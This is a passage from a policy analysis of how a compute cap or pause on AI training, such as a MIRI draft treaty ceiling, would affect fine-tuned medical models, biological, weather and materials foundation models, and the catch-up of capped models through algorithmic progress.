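| 3D CT scans | accuracy | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 3D MRI scans | accuracy | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Pathology image questions | accuracy | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Retina photographs | accuracy | 76.8 | 63.4 |
| Reports on whole pathology slides | word overlap | 49.4 | 12.2 |

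The small model, MedGemma, is far behind Gemini on written exam questions but leads by 9 to 13 points on retina photographs, pathology images and MRI scans. Google trained it on about 168,000 MRI studies from a network of US clinics and 336,000 pathology slides with their reports, none of them public. The largest gap in the table is the least trustworthy because it is measured by word overlap, which is higher when a model phrases a report as the original pathologists did. MedGemma had learned that phrasing from hundreds of thousands of examples, while Gemini could reach the same diagnosis in other words and score badly.

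Google ran these tests itself and drew several of the test sets from the same private collections as the training data, so a hospital with different scanners might see a smaller advantage. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), an outside comparison, also put the earlier 4-billion-parameter MedGemma ahead of GPT-4o on six sets of medical images, but GPT-4o is a general model from 2024.

### Cell2Sentence-Scale and a cancer drug

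In one case from biology, a fine-tuned language model suggested something new. A single-cell experiment measures how active thousands of genes are in each cell. Researchers can turn the result into text that a language model can read, called a "cell sentence", by listing the names of a cell's genes from most to least active. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) notes that this conversion loses very little information.

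Google and Yale University built Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B, which they released in October 2025, by further training Gemma 2 27B, an open general model, on data from more than 50 million cells and on biological text. They then looked for a drug that would help the immune system detect tumours. Many tumours escape because their cells display too few antigens, the protein fragments by which immune cells recognise them. The researchers had the model simulate the effect of over 4,000 drugs, with and without a low level of interferon, an immune signal. It predicted that silmitasertib, a drug already in trials against cancer, would raise antigen display strongly when interferon was present and hardly at all without it.

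Laboratory tests at Yale confirmed the prediction in human cells of a type missing from the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect, interferon alone had a small one, and the two together increased antigen display by about half. The success is narrow because the experiment used cells in a dish, and a single confirmed prediction doesn't show how often the model is right.

The post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP would probably have allowed this work. For a dense model with 27 billion parameters, that covers about 620 billion tokens, or about 12,000 for each of 50 million cells. But training the base model would have exceeded the MIRI ceiling. Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens, which comes to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the ceiling. Smaller versions of Cell2Sentence-Scale failed to find the interferon effect, so the size of the base model may have been essential. During a pause,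 a laboratory could repeat the project on any existing base model, but it could not have a better one trained.

Researchers can also study cells with models trained on cell data alone. In one project, a model of this kind, scGPT, identified cell types better than language models with up to 13 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on cell sentences. Cell2Sentence-Scale is much more competitive with models like scGPT, but it required a large curated dataset and several expensive stages of training.

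### When a fine-tune wins, and for how long

The fine-tuned models that succeeded were trained on private data or on data in a form that general models rarely process, such as MRI volumes and ranked lists of genes, or else their training corrected a habit, such as answering a patient before asking enough questions. Specialisation adds least when the knowledge is public, since the next general model will have been trained on the same textbooks. Cost and privacy can justify a fine-tuned model even when it loses on quality.

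The next general model often arrives quickly. Meditron-70B, a 2023 medical version of Llama 2, soon ranked below Llama 3 8B, a general model with about a ninth of the parameters, on a public ranking of medical question-answering that Jeong and colleagues cite. MedGemma 27B, from 2025, scored 25.7 on the hard exam questions of MedXpertQA, and by 2026 the general Gemma-4-31B scored 53.9 without step-by-step reasoning. MedGemma 27B still led slightly on HealthBench Professional, 40.6 to 37.9, so the benefit of its training in medical conversation lasted longer than its advantage in knowledge.

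A fine-tuned model remains useful until its users can get a general model that does the job better. If it leads by ten points and the available general models gain five points a year, its lead lasts about two years. A pause makes the lead last longer by pushing that yearly gain towards zero, because users keep the same frontier models and new models below the cap start from a weaker position.

A longer useful life for a fine-tuned model matters most where testing is slow. Suppose a hospital needs a year to validate a model for reading scans, and a better general model normally appears 18 months after training. The hospital gets six months of use. If a five-year pause began on the day training ended, the hospital could use the model for four years, and projects that are too expensive for six months of use might become worthwhile. The model would still need occasional retraining as scanners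 and treatments changed, which the cap would easily allow.

A pause doesn't help a fine-tune that already loses to existing frontier models, however. Other fine-tunes would last longer, but partly because the pause would hold back better general models that would have replaced them. Developers can also reuse a good training method on each new base model. NAVER applied its method to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and raised the model's HealthBench Hard score from 35.6 to 50.1. A pause would stop the supply of stronger base models for such methods.

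The two generations of medical Gemma models give an idea of how much performance would be lost that way. Without step-by-step reasoning, KMed-31B scored 56.3 on MedXpertQA, about 31 points more than MedGemma 27B. The general Gemma-4 model already had 28 of those points before NAVER added medical training. On HealthBench Hard, after adjusting for the effect of longer answers, KMed-31B led MedGemma 27B by 20 points, but the new base model accounted for only one of them.

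## Training records of scientific foundation models

Researchers usually train a scientific foundation model from scratch on protein sequences, genomes, weather records or atomic structures, and the whole run uses little compute by the standards of language models. A cap aimed at frontier chatbots could therefore leave most scientific models unaffected. A fine-tuned language model, by contrast, gets its general ability from a base model that may be too large to train under a cap.

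### Which models a cap would stop

Biology has the fullest records. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* identifies 1,196 biology models from a search of about 34,000 papers, nearly all of them released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Known training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier training. The range may miss some large models, because few developers report compute and Epoch has little information on what drug companies train in-house.

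The table shows five of the largest models. Evo 2 comes from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, and is trained to predict the next letter of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. EDEN is a similar model from Basecamp Research, a company that collects DNA from soil, water and other environments. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) gives its training compute. The other two are protein language models, which treat a protein's sequence of amino acids as text. The nonprofit Biohub built ESMC, and AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* gives its compute. Tsinghua University and the company BioMap built xTrimoPGLM, and its compute figure comes from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the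 Context of the AI Directives*.

| Model | Training data | Training compute | Basis | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 7B (2025) | genomes | 1.0 × 10^23 | estimate, 6ND rule | on the 10^23 line |
| ESMC 6B (2026) | proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | developer's figure | between 10^23 and 10^24 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Epoch's estimate | between 10^23 and 10^24 |
| EDEN-28B (2026) | genomes | 1.95 × 10^24 | developer's figure | between 10^24 and 10^25 |
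| Evo 2 40B (2025) | genomes | 2.2 × 10^24 | estimate, 6ND rule | between 10^24 and 10^25 |

None of the five models reaches 10^25 FLOP. Only the two largest genome models exceed 10^24, and each used about twice that. For EDEN, the 6ND rule gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 16% below the developer's figure. An error of that size in the figure for Evo 2 40B would still leave it above the MIRI ceiling.

Some protein language models may also be close to the ceiling. One recent model has 98 billion parameters (Vieira, Handojo and Wilke, 2025, *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*). A model of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. Models built for a single task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, are further below the ceiling. Epoch AI finds that the largest of these specialised models use about a tenth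 as much compute as the largest protein language models, which suggests they use around 10^23 FLOP or less.

The MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would affect more of the field. By early 2024, Epoch AI had counted over a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of 10^23 FLOP. Seeking approval could burden universities, which build most published biology models and rarely have compliance staff.

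### Why scientific models need less compute

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape it folds into. ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026) released with ESMC in May, predicts that shape in three stages. First, ESMC converts the sequence into a list of numbers for each amino acid, using patterns it learned by filling in hidden parts of other proteins. A second network works out how each pair of amino acids is related, refining its estimates over 48 layers, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. Finally, a diffusion model starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible structure.

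ESMFold2 can also use an alignment, which is a set of related proteins from different species lined up with one another. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Alignments and pairwise relations give the network information about geometry that it would otherwise need many more examples to learn.

Biohub kept the parameters of ESMC, a protein language model, fixed while training the rest of ESMFold2. During a pause, a laboratory could do the same with any protein language model it already had, and training the new structure network would fit under most compute caps. Negotiators would have to decide whether training a new network on top of a fixed model counts as post-training.

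A weather model learns from decades of data on temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point of a grid covering the atmosphere. It receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state several hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to days or weeks. Some models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, use diffusion to produce many possible forecasts instead of one, which shows how uncertain the weather is.

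By a rough calculation, a weather model with a billion parameters could train on forty years of hourly global snapshots about 7,000 times before reaching the cap of 10^24 FLOP. A grid with points every quarter of a degree has about a million points for the whole globe. If each token covers a patch of 4 by 4 points, one snapshot is about 65,000 tokens, and the forty-year record is about 23 billion. One pass through that record would use about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Dividing the atmosphere into ten layers would make the record ten times larger and still allow 700 passes. Each new year of weather adds only 2.5% to the record, so the supply of data limits this kind of training long before the cap does.

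Materials models predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Researchers produce much of the training data with quantum-mechanical simulations. These simulations do not adjust a neural network's parameters, so they fall outside the MIRI draft's definition of a training run. A laboratory could therefore keep adding simulated materials to its data during a pause, even if the cap limited the model it trained on them.

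Protein data is plentiful, but there is much less of it than text for training language models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At roughly 300 amino acids each, they contain about 2.1 trillion tokens, about a seventeenth of the text used for Qwen3. A developer could train a 79-billion-parameter model once on all of this data without exceeding 10^24 FLOP.

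Biohub seems to have already gone through its data several times in training ESMC 6B. By the 6ND rule, the model processed about 6.6 trillion tokens, and its training set had about 2.8 billion sequences. That is about 2,400 tokens per sequence, several times the length of a typical protein.

### Whether larger models do better

Researchers disagree about how much protein models gain from size. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) concludes that these models are still undertrained and that larger runs would improve them substantially. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) found diminishing returns and a plateau in the loss in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* After a single pass through a reduced dataset, their model with 35 million parameters reached perplexity comparable to that of ESM-2 15B and xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has almost 3,000 times as many parameters.

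The small model may be less useful despite its similar perplexity, for the same reasons as with language models. Biologists rarely need to guess a missing amino acid. They want to know whether a mutation causes disease, what shape a protein takes or which new protein will bind to a target, and the effect of model size differs between these tasks.

#### Predicting properties from small datasets

Many laboratories use a protein language model only to turn sequences into numbers, then train a small separate model on their own measurements. Vieira and colleagues tested this approach on several biological datasets. ESM-2 650M performed only slightly worse than ESM-2 15B, which is 23 times larger, and ESMC 600M only slightly worse than ESMC 6B. Larger models did not necessarily perform better, especially when the laboratory had few measurements.

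*AutoPeptideML* used four ESM-2 models, ranging from 8 million to 650 million parameters, to predict properties of peptides (short chains of amino acids) and found no relation between model size and performance. Some of the datasets were so small that differences would be hard to detect. The one on crossing the blood-brain barrier had only about 200 training examples. A cap on larger models hardly matters to a laboratory with so little data, because 200 more measurements would probably help it more than a larger model would.

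Vieira and colleagues also suggest why the larger ESM-2 models disappointed. Scaling laws predict the full benefit of a larger model only if its training data grows too, and ESM-2's developers did not increase the data with model size. The result from Vieira and colleagues therefore does not rule out larger gains from a big model trained on more proteins.

#### Predicting structures and designing proteins

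Size helps more with predicting structure. Neurohive reports that the quality of predicted structures rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used to train ESMC. On a test of how antibodies attach to their targets, ESMFold2 produced acceptable structures for 50% of cases from the sequence alone, while AlphaFold 3 did so for 47% with alignments. Each figure has a margin of two points, so the two results may not really differ. With alignments, ESMFold2 reached 53%.

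These are the developer's own results, but they are good evidence that a model trained with well under 10^24 FLOP can improve on its best predecessors. The language model inside ESMFold2 used less than half the compute that xTrimoPGLM-100B used three years earlier. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* also reports that ESMC models match or exceed much larger models of the previous generation. Methods and data have evidently improved enough for protein models to advance without larger training runs.

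Genome models are the best evidence of what would be lost under the MIRI ceiling, because two of them exceeded it. At its rate of compute per token, EDEN-28B would have reached a 10^24 FLOP limit after about 5 trillion of its 9.7 trillion training tokens. During training, Munsamy and colleagues regularly had the model generate recombinases, enzymes that can insert DNA into a genome, and used a structure-prediction program to judge whether they would fold. The program's confidence score was 74 out of 100 for an example generated after 5 trillion tokens and 84 for one generated after 9 trillion. The share of generated enzymes with high scores also rose throughout the run.

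That comparison overstates the loss. A developer who knew about the cap could have trained a 14-billion-parameter model on all the data instead of stopping a larger one halfway. A high confidence score also does not show that an enzyme works. Still, the steady improvement up to the last trillion tokens suggests that more training would have improved EDEN further.

Evo 2 provides a more direct comparison of sizes. The 40-billion-parameter version used about 22 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter one. Brixi and colleagues found that it was better at completing genes, more sensitive to deletions in some small regulatory RNAs, and better at predicting how quickly messenger RNA breaks down. But the two versions ranked fourth and fifth at predicting whether single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA cause disease. One of the three models ahead of them was ESM-1b, a protein model with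 only 650 million parameters, so the right kind of data mattered more for this task than a sixtyfold difference in size.

Evo 2 had an advantage on changes outside protein-coding regions, which ESM-1b cannot evaluate. Both versions of Evo 2 also handled inserted and deleted letters, which the other two leading models, AlphaMissense and GPN-MSA, could not. A large general genome model is therefore most valuable for problems that no specialized model handles well. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would make the next such model harder to build but would not affect most specialized models.

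### Data and laboratory work as limits

Epoch AI judges that the availability and quality of data constrain biological AI more than compute does. An experiment by Munsamy and colleagues helps to explain why. They trained models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion DNA letters from each of two collections. Fragments averaged about 4,000 letters in the public collection and about 18,000 in Basecamp's own. Longer fragments include more of each gene's neighboring genes, which often work together with it.

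The smallest model did better with the public data, but the largest did better with Basecamp's, apparently because it had enough capacity to learn from the longer fragments. By the 6ND rule, training even the largest model took only 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of the MIRI ceiling. Researchers could therefore learn a great deal about data quality under any of the proposed caps. Basecamp has an interest in this result because it sells access to its data, so an independent replication would be valuable.

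Methods can also improve at these sizes. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, also about EDEN, compares three neural-network designs and questions the recent preference for designs that process long sequences efficiently. Brixi and colleagues, by contrast, found that such a design lowered the loss on DNA faster than the standard one. Developers have therefore not settled on the best method, which leaves room for improvement without more compute.

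Experimental measurements grow much more slowly than sequence databases. In 2024, the Protein Data Bank held about 213,000 laboratory-determined structures, and Epoch AI put its growth at 6.5% a year, which would double it in 11 years. The DNA database GenBank was growing by 31% a year, which would double it in under three years. Computer-predicted structures are far more numerous, but a model trained on them can learn the mistakes of the model that produced them.

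Testing a model's suggestions takes laboratory work too. Munsamy and colleagues filtered EDEN's designs down to 818 candidate recombinases and tested 176 of them. They also tested 33 peptides designed to kill bacteria, and 32 worked. A high success rate avoids many failed experiments, but even with more training compute, the peptides would still need work on stability, toxicity and behaviour in the body before anyone could try them as medicines.

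Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announces $1.8 billion in commitments to produce open biological data for AI. Not all of this is new money for experiments, because the total includes computing and more than $500 million that the US government had already invested. The total is still around 200 times the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run if such a run costs $9 million, at the upper end of Epoch's "high millions of dollars", and around 1,800 times the cost if it is $1 million, as MIRI estimates. The funders evidently expect better data to be worth far more than one larger training run.

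More data could eventually make compute the limit, however. R&D World's *Basecamp partners with Anthropic, NVIDIA for genomic database* reports that Basecamp plans to expand the known diversity of genes 100-fold by collecting DNA from over 100 million species. If EDEN's training data grew in proportion, a developer making a single pass through it under a 10^24 FLOP cap could train a model with only about 170 million parameters, or 1.7 billion under a 10^25 cap. Developers would have to leave most of the new data unused or train a model too small to learn much from it. Phil Lorenz, Basecamp's chief technology officer, says that "bigger models alone aren't enough", but the company's own experiment suggests that better data alone may not be enough either.

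Scientists can also spend more compute when they use a model. ESMFold2's success rate on protein complexes rises when it generates up to 1,000 possible structures for each one. Brixi and colleagues improved Evo 2's designs by generating many sequences and using other models to evaluate them. These methods would remain available under a cap on training.

### When a fixed cap would start to bind

The compute used to train biological models has grown quickly, but the growth has slowed. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found average increases of 8 to 10 times a year over the previous six years. Its later analysis, limited to the largest models, found slower growth after a break in the trend. Training compute grew 3.7-fold a year for protein language models from May 2021 (interval 2.0 to 6.0) and 2.2-fold a year for specialised protein models from May 2022 (interval 1.1 to 7.4). For frontier language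 models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

If the rate of growth is g, the time until a model's successors reach a cap is

years = ln(cap / present compute) / ln(g)

The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The first row starts from ESMC 6B in May 2026, and the other rows start from illustrative models in October 2026. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in Epoch's growth rates.

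| Starting point | Yearly growth | Reaches 10^24 FLOP | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC 6B, 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.7-fold | mid-2027 | early 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Protein language model at 10^23 | 3.7-fold | mid-2028 | early 2028 to early 2030 |
| Specialised protein model at 10^23 | 2.2-fold | late 2029 | late 2027 to about 2050 |
| Protein language model at 10^22 | 3.7-fold | 2030 | 2029 to 2033 |

The MIRI ceiling already limits the largest genome models. On these trends, it would start to limit leading protein language models in 2027 or 2028 and many other large biological models around 2030. A two-year pause would therefore have little effect on most of the field, but a ten-year pause could hold back a large part of it.

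Recent releases suggest these dates are too early. EDEN-28B (January 2026) used slightly less training compute than Evo 2 40B (2025), and ESMC 6B used less than xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023). If developers have run short of useful data, or have found that better methods improve models more than added size does, the old growth rates no longer apply. A large new supply of DNA data could restore them.

Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the training compute of the largest genome models could still grow fivefold. If it grew 3.7-fold a year from EDEN's release, it would reach the cap by spring 2027, but a later date is more likely because it did not grow between Evo 2 and EDEN. Other scientific models would stay below the cap for years even if growth resumed at that rate. A cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP would not affect any of the models in the first table for a long time.

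Cost may also hold back growth. Few university groups can spend millions of dollars on a single run. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its dataset were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, including 58 built on ESM-2. Fine-tuning of this kind can continue under the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP. Basecamp, for example, fine-tuned EDEN-28B on about 4 million pairs of recombinases and their DNA targets. At around 1,560 letters a pair, one pass through the data takes about 10^21 FLOP, or 1% of the cap.

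### Scientific models as tools for general models

A scientific model performs a narrow task, such as predicting the shape a sequence will fold into. Someone still has to choose the question, read the literature, plan an experiment and interpret the result. General language models increasingly do parts of this work as agents. Anthropic's *EDEN by Basecamp Research* describes a connection that lets Claude use EDEN to design antibiotics against 11 drug-resistant strains of bacteria and to prioritise vaccine targets. Biohub used an agent-based process to write plain-language descriptions of about 16,000 features it had found in ESMC.

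During a pause, laboratories could replace scientific models such as EDEN or ESMC with better ones that fit under the cap, but for the agent they would have to keep using general models from before the pause, or weaker ones. A cap also seems to limit the agent's work most, because research consists of long tasks and unfamiliar problems. The records of scientific models alone therefore understate the scientific benefit that people would forgo.

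How much they would forgo depends on what a better agent improves. Suppose each round of testing takes a laboratory ten weeks, eight for experiments and two for planning and analysis. An agent that did the planning and analysis instantly would save two weeks, or 20%. An agent that chose experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds would halve the total time, even if each round took as long as before. Faster experiments would make a quick agent more valuable, because planning and analysis would then take up a larger share of each round.

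Agents trained before a pause would also benefit from improved tools. If a new structure model trained under the cap predicts binding more accurately, an old version of Claude can pass the better predictions on to the scientist without further training. This part of scientific progress could continue throughout a pause.

### Lower thresholds for biological models

Some policymakers have favored a stricter limit for biology models, because a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. In October 2023, a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It required companies to report on their safety testing and security but did not prohibit training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

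A pause treaty that banned training above the 10^23 FLOP line would affect science much more than the MIRI ceiling would. It would rule out training successors to ESMC 6B, xTrimoPGLM-100B, EDEN-28B and Evo 2 40B at their present size, and Evo 2 7B would be at about the limit. Protein research could still make progress, because the cap would allow a model with 8 billion parameters to be trained on one pass through the 2.1 trillion tokens of public protein data. Genome research would lose more, because a model trained on one pass through EDEN's DNA data could have only 1.7 billion parameters.

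It is uncertain how much safety such a limit would provide. Epoch AI suspects that compute matters even less for misuse than for biological capabilities in general. Epoch also pointed out a gap in the wording of the 2023 order. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP on around 10 trillion tokens could include every known protein sequence in its training data, and the biological threshold would not apply because those sequences would be a minority of the data.

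Leaving out dangerous data is an alternative to limiting compute. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. The model then showed no ability to predict the effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses, and it did little better than chance at generating such proteins. Evo 2 is above the MIRI ceiling, and it kept most of its scientific use despite the exclusion. The protection is weaker for an open-weight model, because someone with the missing data could restore the ability by fine-tuning.

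Epoch found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of biology models other than frontier language models. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes a risk assessment before the release of ESMC and ESMFold2, and filters for controlled pathogens and toxins on Biohub's website. Biohub also published the weights, so people can run the models on their own computers without the website's filters.

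## Whether models trained under the cap catch up with the last models trained before it

Better methods and data improve general language models as well as protein models. If language models keep improving this way under a cap, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will eventually match the strongest models from before the pause, and users of those older models will have a reason to switch besides price or privacy. How soon this happens depends mainly on how fast better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability.

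### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for reductions in the compute needed to reach a given score, including those that come from better data. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the compute, a run of 10^24 FLOP with that method performs as well as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one. The larger figure is the new run's effective compute.

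The best-known estimate is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with their perplexity on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years)
D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

The best fit implies that the compute needed for a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to a reduction of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

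The 2024 study covers only pretraining, and it assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, its first author, now calls that assumption clearly false. He accepts Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of perplexity, so their estimate also reflects some post-training. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.) They then split each model's capability into two parts:

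capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is what extra compute adds when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

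e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate k. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold progress a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no progress to 50-fold.

### Why catching up is faster than leading

Both studies mainly measure progress at the frontier. Developers under a cap would at first have an easier task, because the model they are trying to match already exists. They can train on its outputs, and they know that its level of capability is achievable and often roughly how its developer reached it. They may also need less compute than that developer used, since the first model to reach a new level has often used more than necessary.

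Aaron Scher, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, tried to measure this catch-up rate directly in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis index, he identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how much the required compute fell each year. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, while an average that gave more weight to thresholds with better data was 57-fold.

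The slopes for individual thresholds ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with far less compute, and nobody had improved training methods that much in a week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both known for their heavy use of compute, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried a similar method in an appendix and got a median of about tenfold, with a range from twofold to 400-fold. They considered the method unreliable.

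Critics of Scher's post also argued that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that many of them make up for less training by reasoning at length before they answer. In one of Scher's own examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, but cost more to use because it wrote so many more tokens. A model trained under the cap could therefore catch up with an earlier model on a benchmark and still cost more to use.

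Scher's own estimate, taking other research into account, is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and he expected some model to reach about the same score with 1.9 × 10^23 within a year. One critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. Qwen 3.5 Flash came fairly close to these forecasts by February 2026. It scored less than two points below the final version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on Epoch's index, and if Alibaba trained it on as much text as Qwen3, it took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

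Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model already has, but doesn't help developers reach higher levels. Developers under a cap would have more capable models to distill from only until they matched the pre-pause frontier. After that, progress would probably slow.

### Catch-up times under each cap

Suppose methods become g times as efficient every year. After T years, a training run at the cap has an effective compute of cap × g^T, measured by the methods in use when the pause began. It matches a pre-pause model trained with F FLOP when cap × g^T = F, so

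T = ln(F / cap) / ln(g)

The table gives the result in years for a frontier model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The third row uses Ho's best guess in the Epoch essay, for which he gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
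| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The 5 × 10^26 FLOP figure is an assumption, because developers of closed frontier models in 2026 do not publish their training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If the true figure is ten times the assumed one, catching up would take another 2.1 years at a threefold yearly gain, 1.3 years at sixfold and ten months at 16-fold.

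Starting the pause later also lengthens the catch-up time. The same report estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, while the cap stays fixed at 10^24 FLOP. Better methods developed during the delay also benefit frontier models, so they don't offset this growth, and each year of delay makes the compute gap at the start of the pause about five times as large. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that adds almost eleven months to the catch-up time.

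Benchmark records allow a rough check on the table. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which was probably trained below 10^24 FLOP, was still slightly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier. The training compute for o3 is unpublished. If it was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, closing the 50-fold gap in ten months would take a yearly gain of about 110-fold. But private tests suggest that benchmark lags should be roughly doubled, and closing the gap in twenty months would take a yearly gain of only about tenfold. Benchmark records therefore settle little, because the estimated gain depends so heavily on the lag. The low end of the table also has independent support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on prices rather than training compute. After adjustment for cheaper hardware, the cost of running an open model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond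 fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

### Gains that depend on growing compute

All these rates come from years in which developers were also using more and more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured progress resulted from that growth. If so, the formula overstates what developers could achieve once compute stopped growing.

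The researchers first tried to reproduce the historical gains in small models. They took a modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The newer components and the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations the researchers did not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold. By contrast, the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

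To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

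| Source of improvement, 2012–2023 | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with compute, and on a logarithmic scale they make up 88% of the total. Developers had both by 2022 and kept benefiting because training compute grew about fourfold a year, which increased the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM without any new invention.

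A cap of 10^24 FLOP is almost 80 times the compute to which the researchers extended their trend, so a capped model would get the full benefit of the Transformer. But a frontier model from before the pause gets that benefit too. With compute fixed, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing, and only new methods and data could close the gap between the two models. If new methods and data improved efficiency only 2.6-fold every eleven years, as in the third row of the table, matching a model trained with 500 times the compute would take more than 70 years.

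That figure is far too pessimistic. The study stops in 2023, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, distillation and most improvements in data. Its main result also extrapolates a trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute, from LSTMs trained with under 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI raised this objection to an earlier version. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to small errors in the slope and that nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as Transformers.

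Comparing models that used similar amounts of compute in different years is a better guide. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, both fall below the MIRI ceiling. Epoch AI treats their training compute as equal and infers an efficiency gain of twofold to fivefold a year from the newer model's higher score on a test of general knowledge. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared by the whole field became 7.5 times as efficient over 29 months, or 2.3-fold a year. Distillation and individual companies' own methods would add to that.

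With a twofold gain each year, models trained under a 10^24 cap would take nine years to catch up, and with a fivefold gain they would take just under four. Better evidence would require measuring the same improvements at several scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists such measurements among the data that researchers still lack.

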